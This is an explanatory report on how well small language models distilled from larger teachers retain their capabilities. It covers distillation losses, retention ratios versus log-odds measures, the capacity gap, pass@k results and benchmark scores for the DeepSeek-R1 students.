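# What small language models keep and lose when distilled from frontier models

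## Distillation and how to measure what a student keeps

Knowledge distillation trains a small, cheap language model (the student) to reproduce the output of a large, expensive one (the teacher). That output can be the teacher's written answers, the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, or the record of its actions on a task. Students often score close to their teachers on headline benchmarks, the widely reported tests with short answers that a program can check, such as AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). This report examines whether they come as close on work that such tests cover thinly: rare facts, unfamiliar problems, long tasks with tools, and machine-learning engineering.

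Which skills students keep affects how much automated AI research would cost and how far it could grow. Such research involves running many copies of a model repeatedly to write code, launch experiments and read the results. Small models need less computing for each step, and *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI start-up Thinking Machines, lists lower running costs among their main advantages. If students keep the skills that research needs, a laboratory could run many more research agents on the same budget, and groups that cannot afford the most capable models could run some too. If students lose those skills, the supply of computing for the largest models would limit automated research, and a small model's good benchmark score would mislead anyone planning around it.

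### From a large model to a small one

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes answers, usually with its reasoning, and the student trains on the text. This is a case of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on fixed example outputs, and it works even if the developer can reach the teacher only through a paid interface. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. A developer with fuller access can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities at each position, which also carry information about answers the teacher nearly gave.

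Both methods usually train the student on text it didn't write, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that on-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher score each token. Thinking Machines compares the training methods to ways of learning chess. Learning from the teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, who plays from positions a novice will rarely reach. Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model on its own attempts and rewards the outcome, is like playing alone and hearing only who won. On-policy distillation is like playing with a coach who grades every move.

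In the remaining method, developers prune the large model itself, removing whole layers or narrowing them, and then use distillation to repair the damage. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) set out an early version, called Minitron. *Ministral 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, describes repeating these steps to go from a parent with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to children with 14, 8 and 3 billion. Each child was trained to match the parent's token probabilities. The children needed between 1 and 3 trillion tokens of training text, which the report compares with 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Qwen3.

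Parameter counts are only a rough guide to how much compute a model needs, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters and uses about 22 billion of them per token.

Shrinking a model is now only one of several uses of distillation. Hugging Face's overview *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how developers train a separate RL specialist for each domain and then merge the specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V4 this way, and Nvidia used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. These teachers are usually the same size as the student. In Cursor's Composer 2.5, the teacher is the same model as the student, but its instructions include a hint that the student does not see. So "distilled" in a technical report no longer implies that the model is a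 smaller copy of a better one.

Developers sell many cheap models beside their flagships without saying whether they used distillation to train them. Mistral published its recipe in detail, but Hugging Face could only infer that Google used some distillation for Gemma 4, because the model's post-training resembled that of Gemma 3, whose report mentions a large teacher. It is therefore best to call a cheaper model released beside a flagship a smaller family member, and to use "distilled" only when the developer says so. A score gap between family members shows what a buyer gives up by choosing the cheaper one, but not how much of the gap comes from distillation.

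### Ratios, odds and the difficulty of the test

The usual measure of what a student keeps is the retention ratio, the student's score divided by the teacher's. If the teacher solves 80% of a test and the student solves 72%, the student retains 90% of the teacher's score. Both models must take the test under the same conditions. On agentic tests, where a model acts through tools, that includes using the same harness, which is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions.

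In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) cut a quarter of the layers out of several small open models, then trained each pruned model on answers that the intact one had written. A pruned Llama model retained nearly 90% of the original accuracy on classification tests, where it only had to pick among given options, but 63.4% on tests that required it to write something, such as a worked solution or a program. This kind of contrast is common. The written tests are also harder, and Shrestha and colleagues grant that this explains some of the drop, so the contrast alone doesn't show that pruning damages reasoning in particular. The remaining question is how much of the drop difficulty could cause by itself.

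An invented example gives an idea. Suppose a model's chance p of solving a problem depends only on its ability minus the problem's difficulty, through the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Let the teacher have ability 2 and the student ability 1, and give them three tests.

| Difficulty (invented) | Teacher | Student | Retention ratio | Difference in points | Log-odds gap |
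|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 95% | 88% | 92% | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 27% | 54% | 23 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 38% | 3 | 1 |

This student is one unit weaker than its teacher at everything, but its retention falls from 92% to 54% as the test gets harder. Retention approaches 100% on very easy tests and e^(−1), about 37%, on very hard ones. A larger drop on a harder test therefore does not by itself show that the student lost a particular skill. Someone who saw only the first two rows, labeled "school mathematics" and "research engineering" instead of by difficulty, might wrongly conclude that skill in research engineering is lost in distillation.

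The last column stays constant because it uses a different scale, log-odds. The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p/(1−p)), and under the logistic formula they equal ability minus difficulty. Subtracting the student's log-odds from the teacher's cancels the difficulty and leaves the difference in ability, which is the log-odds gap.

The formula itself is a standard one. It is the Rasch model, the simplest in item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around educational testing. Its weak point, as *Lost in Benchmarks* (2025) notes, is the assumption that every question separates strong from weak candidates equally sharply. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, drop that assumption when they put AI models and benchmarks on one scale. Their version gives each benchmark its own slope α:

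score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty)), where σ is the logistic function

They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. When the formula includes a slope α, the log-odds gap is α times the difference in capability. On a benchmark with slope 2, the invented pair would have a gap of 2, even though neither model had changed.

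The slope gets flatter as a benchmark's problems vary more widely in difficulty. If the first two invented tests are combined in equal parts, the teacher scores 73% and the student 57%. The log-odds gap computed from these averages is 0.67, although it is exactly 1 on every problem. So difficulty still distorts the log-odds gap, but less than it distorts the retention ratio.

Log-odds are also a poor measure near 0% and 100%, where a small change in accuracy changes them a lot. A teacher at 99% and a student at 98% are 0.70 apart in log-odds, but on a 100-question test they differ by one question. At 100% the log-odds are infinite.

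Guessing can inflate retention ratios on multiple-choice tests. As Ho and colleagues point out, a model that picks at random on a four-option test typically scores 25%. On a two-option test it scores 50%, so if the teacher scores 80%, a model that knew nothing would have a retention ratio of 62.5%. The pruned Llama kept about that much on its written tests. Some of the classification tests in the same comparison, such as WinoGrande, have only two options, so guessing probably explains part of the gap between 90% retention on classification and 63% on written tests.

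The choice of measure can change which student looks better. In a further experiment, Shrestha and colleagues trained the whole pruned model on the intact model's solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, then tested it on new problems from the same set. The pruned Qwen model scored 65.2%, against 89.4% for the original, and the pruned Llama scored at best 51.5%, against 79.3%. Qwen kept more by retention ratio (73% against 65%) but also lost more by log-odds gap (1.50 against 1.28). Both comparisons are valid because a ratio of scores and a difference in log-odds measure different things.

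A fraction of a score is meaningful, but a fraction of a capability is meaningful only if capability has a true zero, as length does. The Ministral 3 report makes a claim about capability when it says that its pruned models "retain a large fraction of the teacher's capability". Capability has no true zero on the scale of Ho and colleagues, because adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. The invented teacher and student could equally have abilities of 102 and 101, which would change the ratio between them. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, object on the same ground to a published claim that one group of people gained "three times more happiness" than another.

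Clinical psychologists have long faced the problem of showing that a specific skill is missing. *Windows to the soul*, a review of vision research on schizophrenia, explains that people with the illness do worse than healthy controls on practically every task, so a low score on one task is weak evidence of a deficit in the faculty it is meant to test.

One way to tell specific damage from general weakness is to look for failures on easy problems, where a student that is only weaker overall should seldom fail. Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from intact models and asked for the first token of the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Across 200 such problems, accuracy dropped substantially when the missing layer came from near the middle of the Llama model. The difficulty of the problems can hardly explain the drop, and neither can the length of a written solution, since the models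 didn't have to write one. This is good evidence of specific damage, but the damage came from pruning, and the models had no repair training afterwards.

Another approach is to compare the student with a third model that has similar headline scores but was not distilled. If a single ability governed everything, whichever of the two did better on one test would do better on all of them, apart from noise. So if the student is level with the other model or slightly ahead on AIME but clearly behind on machine-learning engineering, the difficulty of the engineering test cannot be the reason. This reasoning relies on a general rule in measurement theory, which *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* states for experiments on babies. When two lines on a graph of results drift apart without crossing, stretching the scale in some way can always make them parallel,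 but no stretching can do so if they cross.

Even then, distillation may not be the cause. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. They take this as weak evidence that developers optimize for different things. A student's abilities can be uneven because its teacher's were, or because of training unrelated to the teacher. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes versions of item response theory that give each model several abilities. These versions can represent an uneven profile, but finding its cause requires a comparison in which only the distillation differs.

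### Losses outside the main metric

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, April 2026) is a position paper about the losses that distillation papers leave unmeasured. Wang argues from existing studies and runs no new experiments.

Wang challenges what he calls the retention assumption. When a paper reports that a student roughly matches its teacher on the main metric, readers, and sometimes authors, assume that the student also roughly matches the teacher on every other capability that matters in use, such as knowing when to decline a question or noticing its own mistakes. This does not follow, because training constrains only the outputs that the student had to match, on the inputs that the developer chose, and the main metric checks only part of that. Wang describes distillation as a lossy projection, in which the student may match the teacher in the dimensions that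 someone observed and differ in all the rest.

For the difference in one capability c, which Wang calls an off-metric distillation loss, he gives a formula:

Δ_c = E[ d_c( φ_c(T, x), φ_c(S, x) ) ], with x drawn from D_c

Here D_c is a set of inputs on which the capability matters, φ_c is an observable proxy for the capability, d_c measures how far apart two observations are, and E is the average. For calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), φ_c might be the confidence each model reports, and D_c might be a set of ambiguous questions. Wang worries about cases where m(S) ≈ m(T) but Δ_c is large.

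The logic is hard to fault, but the invented teacher and student from above also meet the condition. They score 99.9% and 99.8% on a test of difficulty −5, which is equal for any practical purpose, and 50% and 27% on a test of difficulty 2. An easy main metric can hide a general weakness, which then appears as an "off-metric loss" on harder problems. This hardly matters to somebody deciding whether to use the student, which will fail either way. It matters a good deal for the claim that distillation removes research skills in particular, because a large Δ_c can come from either a selective loss or a general one. The formula also treats any difference as distance, so a student that improved on its teacher would show a large Δ_c as well. Wang sees this second problem and asks authors to separate harmful losses from intended corrections.

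He sorts the possible losses into nine kinds.

| Kind of loss | What the main score may still show | What the student may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive distribution | The same top answer | The teacher's spread of probability over other answers |
| Representation and relation | Similar outputs | Internal structure behind those outputs |
| Capability boundary | Average accuracy | Reliability on out-of-distribution inputs (unlike the training data), under attack, or for subgroups |
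| Privacy and memorization | Usefulness on the task | The teacher's privacy profile: the student may leak different training examples |
| Calibration and abstention | Correct answers when forced to answer | A sense of when not to answer |
| Process and on-policy stability | A right answer or plausible reasoning | Self-checking and recovery from its own errors |
| Grounding and provenance | Factual-looking text | Sound choice and citation of evidence |
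| Safety boundary | A good overall safety score | Refusals in the right places |
| Long tail and diversity | Common patterns | Rare cases, including minority classes |

The table lists losses that may occur, and Wang warns against assuming that every student suffers all of them. The evidence for its rows is uneven. His strongest single case is a 2025 study of distilled code models by Awal, Rochan and Roy, who changed programs without altering their behavior and checked whether student and teacher still responded alike. By Wang's account, they found performance drops under attack up to 285% greater in students than in teachers, and differences in behavior of up to 62% that ordinary accuracy had missed. Both figures are maximums, and the method applies only to code. The last row relies on studies of model collapse, in which models train repeatedly on generated data. That process differs considerably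 from one student learning once from one teacher, and the studies provide little direct evidence about long-tail knowledge, the facts that appear rarely in training text.

Wang also claims that papers on distillation usually report the retained score on the main task, often with the model's size, speed or training cost, while calibration, robustness and other properties are covered in separate specialist studies. An appendix lists 50 works and labels each by the kind of evidence it offers. From this list, Wang concludes that the field can already measure many particular losses but has no general norm requiring authors to say which losses matter. He gives no tallies, though, and says the list is "not a systematic meta-analysis". A fair number of the 50 works are not about distillation, including the papers that introduced model cards and retrieval-augmented generation. The pattern he describes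 is plausible, but readers can't tell from his list what share of distillation papers leave out their losses.

Wang's remedy is to include a short Distillation Loss Statement in every such paper. Authors would name the intended use, the main metric and the other capabilities that the use depends on, then report what they tested, which losses they found or never measured, and why they accept them. Wang sets no thresholds because a calibration error that is harmless in a toy classifier could be dangerous in a medical assistant. Of his cases, agents that write code and use tools are the closest to automated research. For these, he wants authors to examine the trajectory, which is the full record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, as well as the rate of solved tasks. They would check how the student debugs, whether it writes tests, and whether it recovers from its own failed attempts.

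## What the training signal carries from teacher to student

A distillation run repeats one small step many thousands of times. The developer picks a prompt, and the teacher supplies an answer or a set of probabilities. A formula called the loss measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's, and an optimizer adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss. The student can miss a skill because no prompt asks for it, the teacher's answer doesn't show it, the loss puts little emphasis on it, or the student is too small to learn it.

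### What the loss compares

If the developer can read the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn from them directly. A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function σ then exponentiates the logits and divides by their total to get probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss at one position in the text as

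L = −τ² Σ_a σ_a(z_T/τ) · log σ_a(z_S/τ)

Here z_T and z_S are the logits of teacher and student, a runs over the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature. A temperature above 1 flattens both distributions, so unlikely tokens count for more. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at τ = 1, but 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at τ = 2. The factor τ² offsets the smaller weight updates that a high temperature would otherwise cause. Flattening doesn't always help. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at τ = 1.

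When only the teacher's text is available, the loss is simpler. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, give it as

L = −Σ log P_S(r, y | x)

where x is the question, r the teacher's written reasoning, y its final answer, and P_S the probability that the student would write exactly that text. This amounts to the earlier loss at τ = 1 with the teacher's probabilities replaced by 100% on the token it actually wrote. It is the usual choice for distilling written reasoning, since commercial models tend to hide their logits and models from different families cut text into different tokens. The sum runs only over questions that the teacher answered correctly, so the student never trains on the ones its teacher failed.

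The content of the teacher's text matters a great deal, even when the teacher is no larger than the student. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on correct answers to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Training on its own correct answers raised the model's accuracy on 500 unseen problems from 54.9% to 58.7%. Training on correct answers from a copy of the same model that had been through reinforcement learning raised it to 64.5%, slightly above the copy's own 63.6%.

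### Spreading out or concentrating

Minimizing the loss on the teacher's probabilities is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It gives different values in its two directions:

forward: KL(T‖S) = Σ_a T(a) · ln( T(a) / S(a) )

reverse: KL(S‖T) = Σ_a S(a) · ln( S(a) / T(a) )

T(a) and S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to answer a. Both directions equal zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. A small student usually can't, so the choice of direction matters.

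In a hypothetical example, a problem has an algebraic solution, a geometric solution and a tempting mistake. The teacher uses algebra 49.5% of the time, uses geometry 49.5%, and makes the mistake 1%. The student is too small to copy this mixture and must end up in one of two states.

| Invented student | Algebra | Geometry | Mistake | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
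| Concentrated | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread-out student because it weights each answer by the teacher's probability. The concentrated student hardly ever gives the geometric answer, which adds 0.495 × ln(49.5), or 1.93, to its forward KL. Reverse KL weights each answer by the student's probability, so the same neglect barely changes the total. The spread-out student's reverse KL rises by 1.17 because it makes a mistake that the teacher nearly always avoids, and the concentrated student ends up with the lower total.

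On a test that accepts either method, the concentrated student and its teacher both score 99%, while the spread-out student scores 67%. But the concentrated student has almost lost the non-algebraic method, which would show only on a problem where algebra fails.

Training on the teacher's text works in the forward direction, because averaging over many teacher answers recovers the teacher's probabilities, though filtering for correct answers changes them somewhat. On-policy distillation often uses the reverse direction. Hugging Face reports that DeepSeek used it to merge specialist teachers into DeepSeek-V4. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) describes a similar contrast for single tokens, in which classical distillation emphasizes tokens the teacher is confident about and many on-policy versions emphasize tokens the student is likely to write.

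### Skills that the prompts leave out

The total loss and the weight update are both sums with one term for each training prompt, so a prompt outside the training set adds nothing to either. If no prompt asks the student to find out why a training run failed, no term measures how well it does this, and no update corrects it when it does badly. Its debugging may still change, because all its skills share the same weights. Practice at mathematics could teach habits that help with debugging or overwrite something that debugging needs, and the loss would be the same in either case.

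Kajitsuka and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the choice of examples matters. They trained small Qwen2.5 students on puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, using solutions from either a 14-billion-parameter teacher or a 72-billion-parameter one. On a task that involves closing brackets in the right order, the smaller teacher solved 49 of the training puzzles and the larger one solved 90. The two teachers' students differed in accuracy by an average of 18.5 points. When both groups trained only on the 44 puzzles that both teachers had solved, the difference shrank to 3.25 points. On a word-sorting task, it shrank from 5 points to 1.75.

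Most of the larger teacher's advantage on these two tasks came from the extra examples it solved rather than from better explanations. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of having more examples from the effect of having harder ones, because the puzzles that only one teacher could solve were probably harder.

Distillation on mathematics problems can make a student worse at mathematics. Kajitsuka and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment in which students with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters trained on about 5,000 solved MATH problems. Unlike the original experiment, theirs also measured each student's score before distillation. On five mathematics tests, most of the students scored lower after distillation than before. The students' developer had already trained them, and runs with fewer weight updates lost less, which suggests that distillation moved the weights away from a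 good starting point. Kajitsuka and colleagues treat the exact cause as open.

### The student's own mistakes

Small errors accumulate when a student has trained only on its teacher's text. If the student has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each token of writing something its teacher never would, it has only a 14% chance of completing a 2,000-token solution without doing so. After the first error, the student is continuing a kind of text it never trained on, which makes further errors more likely. Long answers suffer most, so tests with short answers may not reveal the problem.

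On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text, reduces this mismatch. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) set out the method. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it, the writing and scoring happen inside the training loop, so the student writes new text as its weights change. With reverse KL the objective is

L = E[ Σ_t KL( S(· | x, y_<t) ‖ T(· | x, y_<t) ) ], with y written by the student

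where y_<t is everything the student has written before position t. If the student makes a false step in a proof, the teacher's probabilities at the next position show what a stronger model would write after that step, which may be a correction. The teacher's own solutions would seldom contain such a moment.

On-policy distillation also takes less compute than RL. Hugging Face reports that Qwen3's developers used it for their small models and got better results than RL with about a tenth of the GPU hours, though this is the developers' account of their own training method.

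On-policy distillation has its own coverage problem because the teacher scores only what the student generates. A student that never begins a geometric proof gets no guidance on how to finish one. The teacher's probabilities can make an opening word such as "triangle" more likely, but they can't guide the rest of the argument until the student starts generating it. Better prompts only partly solve this, since the parts of a problem the student reaches still depend on what it tends to generate.

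The teacher may also give poor guidance on clumsy text that it would never have written. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) lists this among the causes proposed by earlier studies. It also identifies a failure that recurs across models and tasks, in which the loss stops falling while the student is still far from matching its teacher.

### When a stronger teacher is worse

Beyond some point, a stronger teacher produces a weaker student, so the best available teacher is not always the best choice. This finding is known as the capacity gap.

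In on-policy distillation, a more capable teacher isn't always a better one. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher tested, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters further trained by RL, was the one that failed. A teacher was more likely to succeed if its token-by-token scores separated the student's correct attempts from its wrong ones. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two teachers with broadly similar test scores. The student learned more from the teacher whose likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's at the start, which was the one trained by RL. So RL doesn't make a model a bad teacher in general, and much depends on the student.

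*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that the best teacher can change with the student's size. It ranks teachers by how well their signal aligns with a useful weight update. For a 0.6-billion-parameter student, the best signal came from a model that had been given a correct solution, often the student itself. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, a separate 8-billion-parameter model gave the best signal on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

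Busbridge and colleagues offer the most systematic account, from experiments in which the student learned general text prediction from a teacher. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured cross-entropy, the average error in predicting the next token of ordinary web text, and fitted this law:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁·L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

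L_S is the student's error and L_T the teacher's. N_S is the student's number of parameters, D_S the number of tokens it learns from, and L̃_S the error it would reach by ordinary training on that much text. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experimental results.

A better teacher has a smaller L_T, which lowers the first term. It also raises the rest of the formula, which measures how far the student falls short of imitating its teacher. As the teacher improves, a given student's error falls at first, then rises once the growing difficulty of imitation outweighs the gain. The turning point depends on how easily each model learns, so a difference in size is only one way to produce the gap.

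The law fits their data to within about 1%, and the teacher's size and training data matter only through its error. It makes three predictions that bear on cheap models:

- The best teacher for a student becomes stronger as the student grows.
- With enough tokens or computing, ordinary training catches up with distillation or overtakes it.
- Distillation saves computing only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, since training a teacher for the sake of one student costs more than it returns.

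A frontier laboratory easily meets the last condition because it trains the large model anyway. But the law describes only the average error over web text, so two students with the same average could still differ in programming or in rare facts.

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) studied distillation during pretraining, the first and longest phase of a model's training. They found that the student's gains could level off or even reverse as the teacher was given more parameters or more training. With a suitable mix of ordinary and distillation losses, small and undertrained teachers improved students larger than themselves.

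### How much the gap matters in practice

For written reasoning, the evidence is more mixed. Kajitsuka and colleagues argue that earlier studies made the gap look more important than it is. Those studies trained students only on problems that both teachers had solved, which removed the stronger teacher's additional examples. A remedy that mixed solutions from two teachers had seemed to work, largely because its settings produced a tenth as many weight updates in an experiment where updates were harmful.

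Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore ran a new comparison on 15 BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which teachers did much better than students. Students could use everything their teacher had solved. They counted a task as showing a capacity gap if the weaker teacher produced better results in the smallest students and this advantage faded or reversed in larger ones. Among tasks where distillation helped, this pattern appeared in 8 of 11 when the teachers differed in size, and in 2 of 10 when they differed in the length of their reasoning. With teachers from Google's Gemma 2 family, it appeared in 1 of 5.

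The conclusion that the gap "does not consistently dominate" sounds mild for a count of eight out of 11. But the count is shaky, because most results come from one training run and about 100 test questions. When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four tasks with three random seeds each, no gap persisted across seeds. Some results also contradicted the capacity gap theory, which predicts that the smaller student should have trouble with the larger teacher. On multistep arithmetic, a student with 0.5 billion parameters rose from 27% to 58% with the smaller teacher and to 89% with the larger one. A student with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 67% to 83% with the smaller teacher but fell to 65% with the larger one.

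They advise choosing the stronger teacher when the candidates differ substantially on the task and distillation has been shown to help. Across all 15 tasks and four student sizes, students of the 72-billion-parameter teacher averaged 67.95%, only about half a point above the 67.49% for students of the 14-billion-parameter teacher. The larger teacher's clearest advantages came on tasks where it had solved many more examples than the smaller one.

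Another response is to change the teacher. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained teachers to imitate their students, so that the teachers' answers would be easier to follow. This worked briefly, but then made the teacher much less accurate. On questions about dates, one teacher's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.8%, and the accuracy of students distilled from it peaked at 38.5% before dropping to 29.0%.

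TeacherGRPO uses RL to adapt the teacher instead. The teacher earns reward for correct answers and for next-token probabilities close to the student's. The second reward at first applies only to the tokens where the two models differ most. Longer responses reduce the reward, but the penalty is smaller at steps where either model is uncertain, because those steps probably matter to the argument. The adapted teacher then trains the student in the usual way. Lei and colleagues tested this with a Qwen teacher of 3 billion parameters and a student of 0.5 billion, and with a Gemma teacher of 1 billion and a student of 270 million. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of reasoning and common sense.

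| Distillation method | Qwen student: original teacher | Qwen student: adapted teacher | Gemma student: original teacher | Gemma student: adapted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities | 39.2% | 45.5% | 24.1% | 27.1% |
| Teacher's written answers | 37.4% | 41.1% | 23.0% | 25.6% |
| Stored student answers, scored by the teacher | 36.8% | 41.4% | 24.0% | 27.4% |

The gains average about 4.9 points for Qwen and 3.0 for Gemma. Lei and colleagues claim 7.4 and 3.6 in their text, but their own results don't support those figures. The Qwen student gained between 0.6 and 2.5 points on MATH, where it has to work out an answer instead of choosing one.

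Some of the improvement may come from students learning the answer format rather than reasoning better. One of the four tests, StrategyQA, uses true-or-false questions, so guessing should score around 50%. The untrained Qwen student scored 35.8%, and after training on the adapted teacher's probabilities it scored 44.5%. A score that far below chance usually means that a model often fails to give its answer in the required form, and a teacher that is easier to imitate could help with the form alone. The experiment is decent evidence that tiny students learn more from an adapted teacher, but its students are far smaller than most that a research laboratory would consider, so it is weak evidence about the capacity gap in larger ones.

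### Easy questions gain, hard ones may lose

Kim and colleagues compared distillation with RL to find out whether either lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They distinguish between accuracy, the chance of a correct answer in one attempt, and pass@256, the share of questions the model gets right at least once in 256 attempts. The two can move in opposite directions. In their example, a model that solves three questions with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 0.3% has an accuracy of 60% and an expected pass@256 of about 85%. A model with a 50% chance on each question has lower accuracy but will almost certainly solve all three within 256 attempts.

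On the 500 MATH test problems, RL raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 54.9% to 63.6%, while pass@256 stayed at 95.8%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the training method, in which the model makes several attempts at each question and learns from the contrast between good and bad ones. If a model solves a question twice in 256 attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain no success 94% of the time. When that happens, the model learns nothing from the question, and updates from easier questions may further lower its chance of solving it.

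To study distillation, Kim and colleagues compared two students built from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. One was DeepSeek's published R1-Distill model, trained on up to 800,000 answers from the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They trained the other themselves, aiming to teach it reasoning patterns without new knowledge. They removed every training question that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. For each remaining question, they kept up to four correct solutions from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

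The reasoning-only student's accuracy on MATH rose from 60% to 68%, but its advantage over the base model disappeared as the number of attempts grew. DeepSeek's student stayed ahead throughout. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 70.0%, against the base model's 56.7%, a difference of four problems out of 30. The base model solved no more problems with 512 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) had already found that a DeepSeek student with 7 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model, while models trained with RL did not.

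The losses were on the hardest problems that the base model could still solve. The base model solved 18 MATH test problems between one and four times in 256 attempts. Of these, the reasoning-only student never solved 7, and DeepSeek's student never solved 2. Of the 34 problems that the base model solved 5 to 16 times, the reasoning-only student dropped to a lower success group on 10, and DeepSeek's student did so on none.

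Chance accounts for some of this. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 256 on a problem will fail all 256 attempts 37% of the time, so retesting the unchanged base model would also have left some previously solved problems unsolved. The difference between the two students is stronger evidence than either count alone, because chance affects both.

Kim and colleagues' experiment can't establish their conclusion that distillation expands what a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge. DeepSeek's student had a different teacher from the reasoning-only student and trained on more than 25 times as many answers, and nobody measured which knowledge was new to it. A teacher's solution may also contain new knowledge even when the base model sometimes solves the question. The choice of training questions would explain the result equally well, since the reasoning-only student trained only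 on questions the base model could sometimes solve. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to give two students equal numbers of solutions from the same teacher and vary only whether the base model could ever solve the questions.

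## Scores on standard benchmarks

In the series that developers published in 2025, students with at least 14 billion parameters usually kept more than 80% of their teacher's score on headline benchmarks. Smaller students kept less, and the amount depended heavily on the test.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The first large public series of distilled models came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. Its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion per token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. About 600,000 of the examples are worked solutions from an intermediate version of R1. The rest cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.

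The table gives accuracy on a single attempt, with the retention ratio in parentheses. MATH-500 has 500 problems from the MATH dataset, GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA, and LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0% (88%) | 94.5% (97%) | 65.2% (91%) | 57.5% (87%) |
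| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6% (91%) | 94.3% (97%) | 62.1% (87%) | 57.2% (87%) |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7% (87%) | 93.9% (97%) | 59.1% (83%) | 53.1% (81%) |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4% (63%) | 89.1% (92%) | 49.0% (69%) | 39.6% (60%) |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5% (70%) | 92.8% (95%) | 49.1% (69%) | 37.6% (57%) |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9% (36%) | 83.9% (86%) | 33.8% (47%) | 16.9% (26%) |

The gap between the best and worst retention ratios grows as students get smaller, from about 10 points for the two largest to 16 at 14 billion parameters, 38 at 7 billion and about 60 at 1.5 billion. Based on these ratios, very small students may appear to keep their mathematics and lose their programming.

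The log-odds gaps don't support that conclusion. The 1.5-billion-parameter student trails its teacher by 2.3 on AIME, 1.9 on MATH-500, 1.6 on GPQA Diamond and 2.3 on LiveCodeBench. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing raises the student's score there. If both models guess at random on questions they can't solve, the student can solve about 12% of the questions and the teacher 62%, and the gap becomes 2.5. So the student is roughly two log-odds units weaker on all four tests, and most of the spread in retention comes from the tests' difficulty.

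The 32-billion-parameter student has its highest retention ratio on MATH-500, but also its largest log-odds gap (0.78, against about 0.4 on the other three benchmarks), because it makes twice as many mistakes there as its teacher. Log-odds are unreliable when scores are this close to 100%, but the retention ratio of 97% doesn't show the doubling in mistakes.

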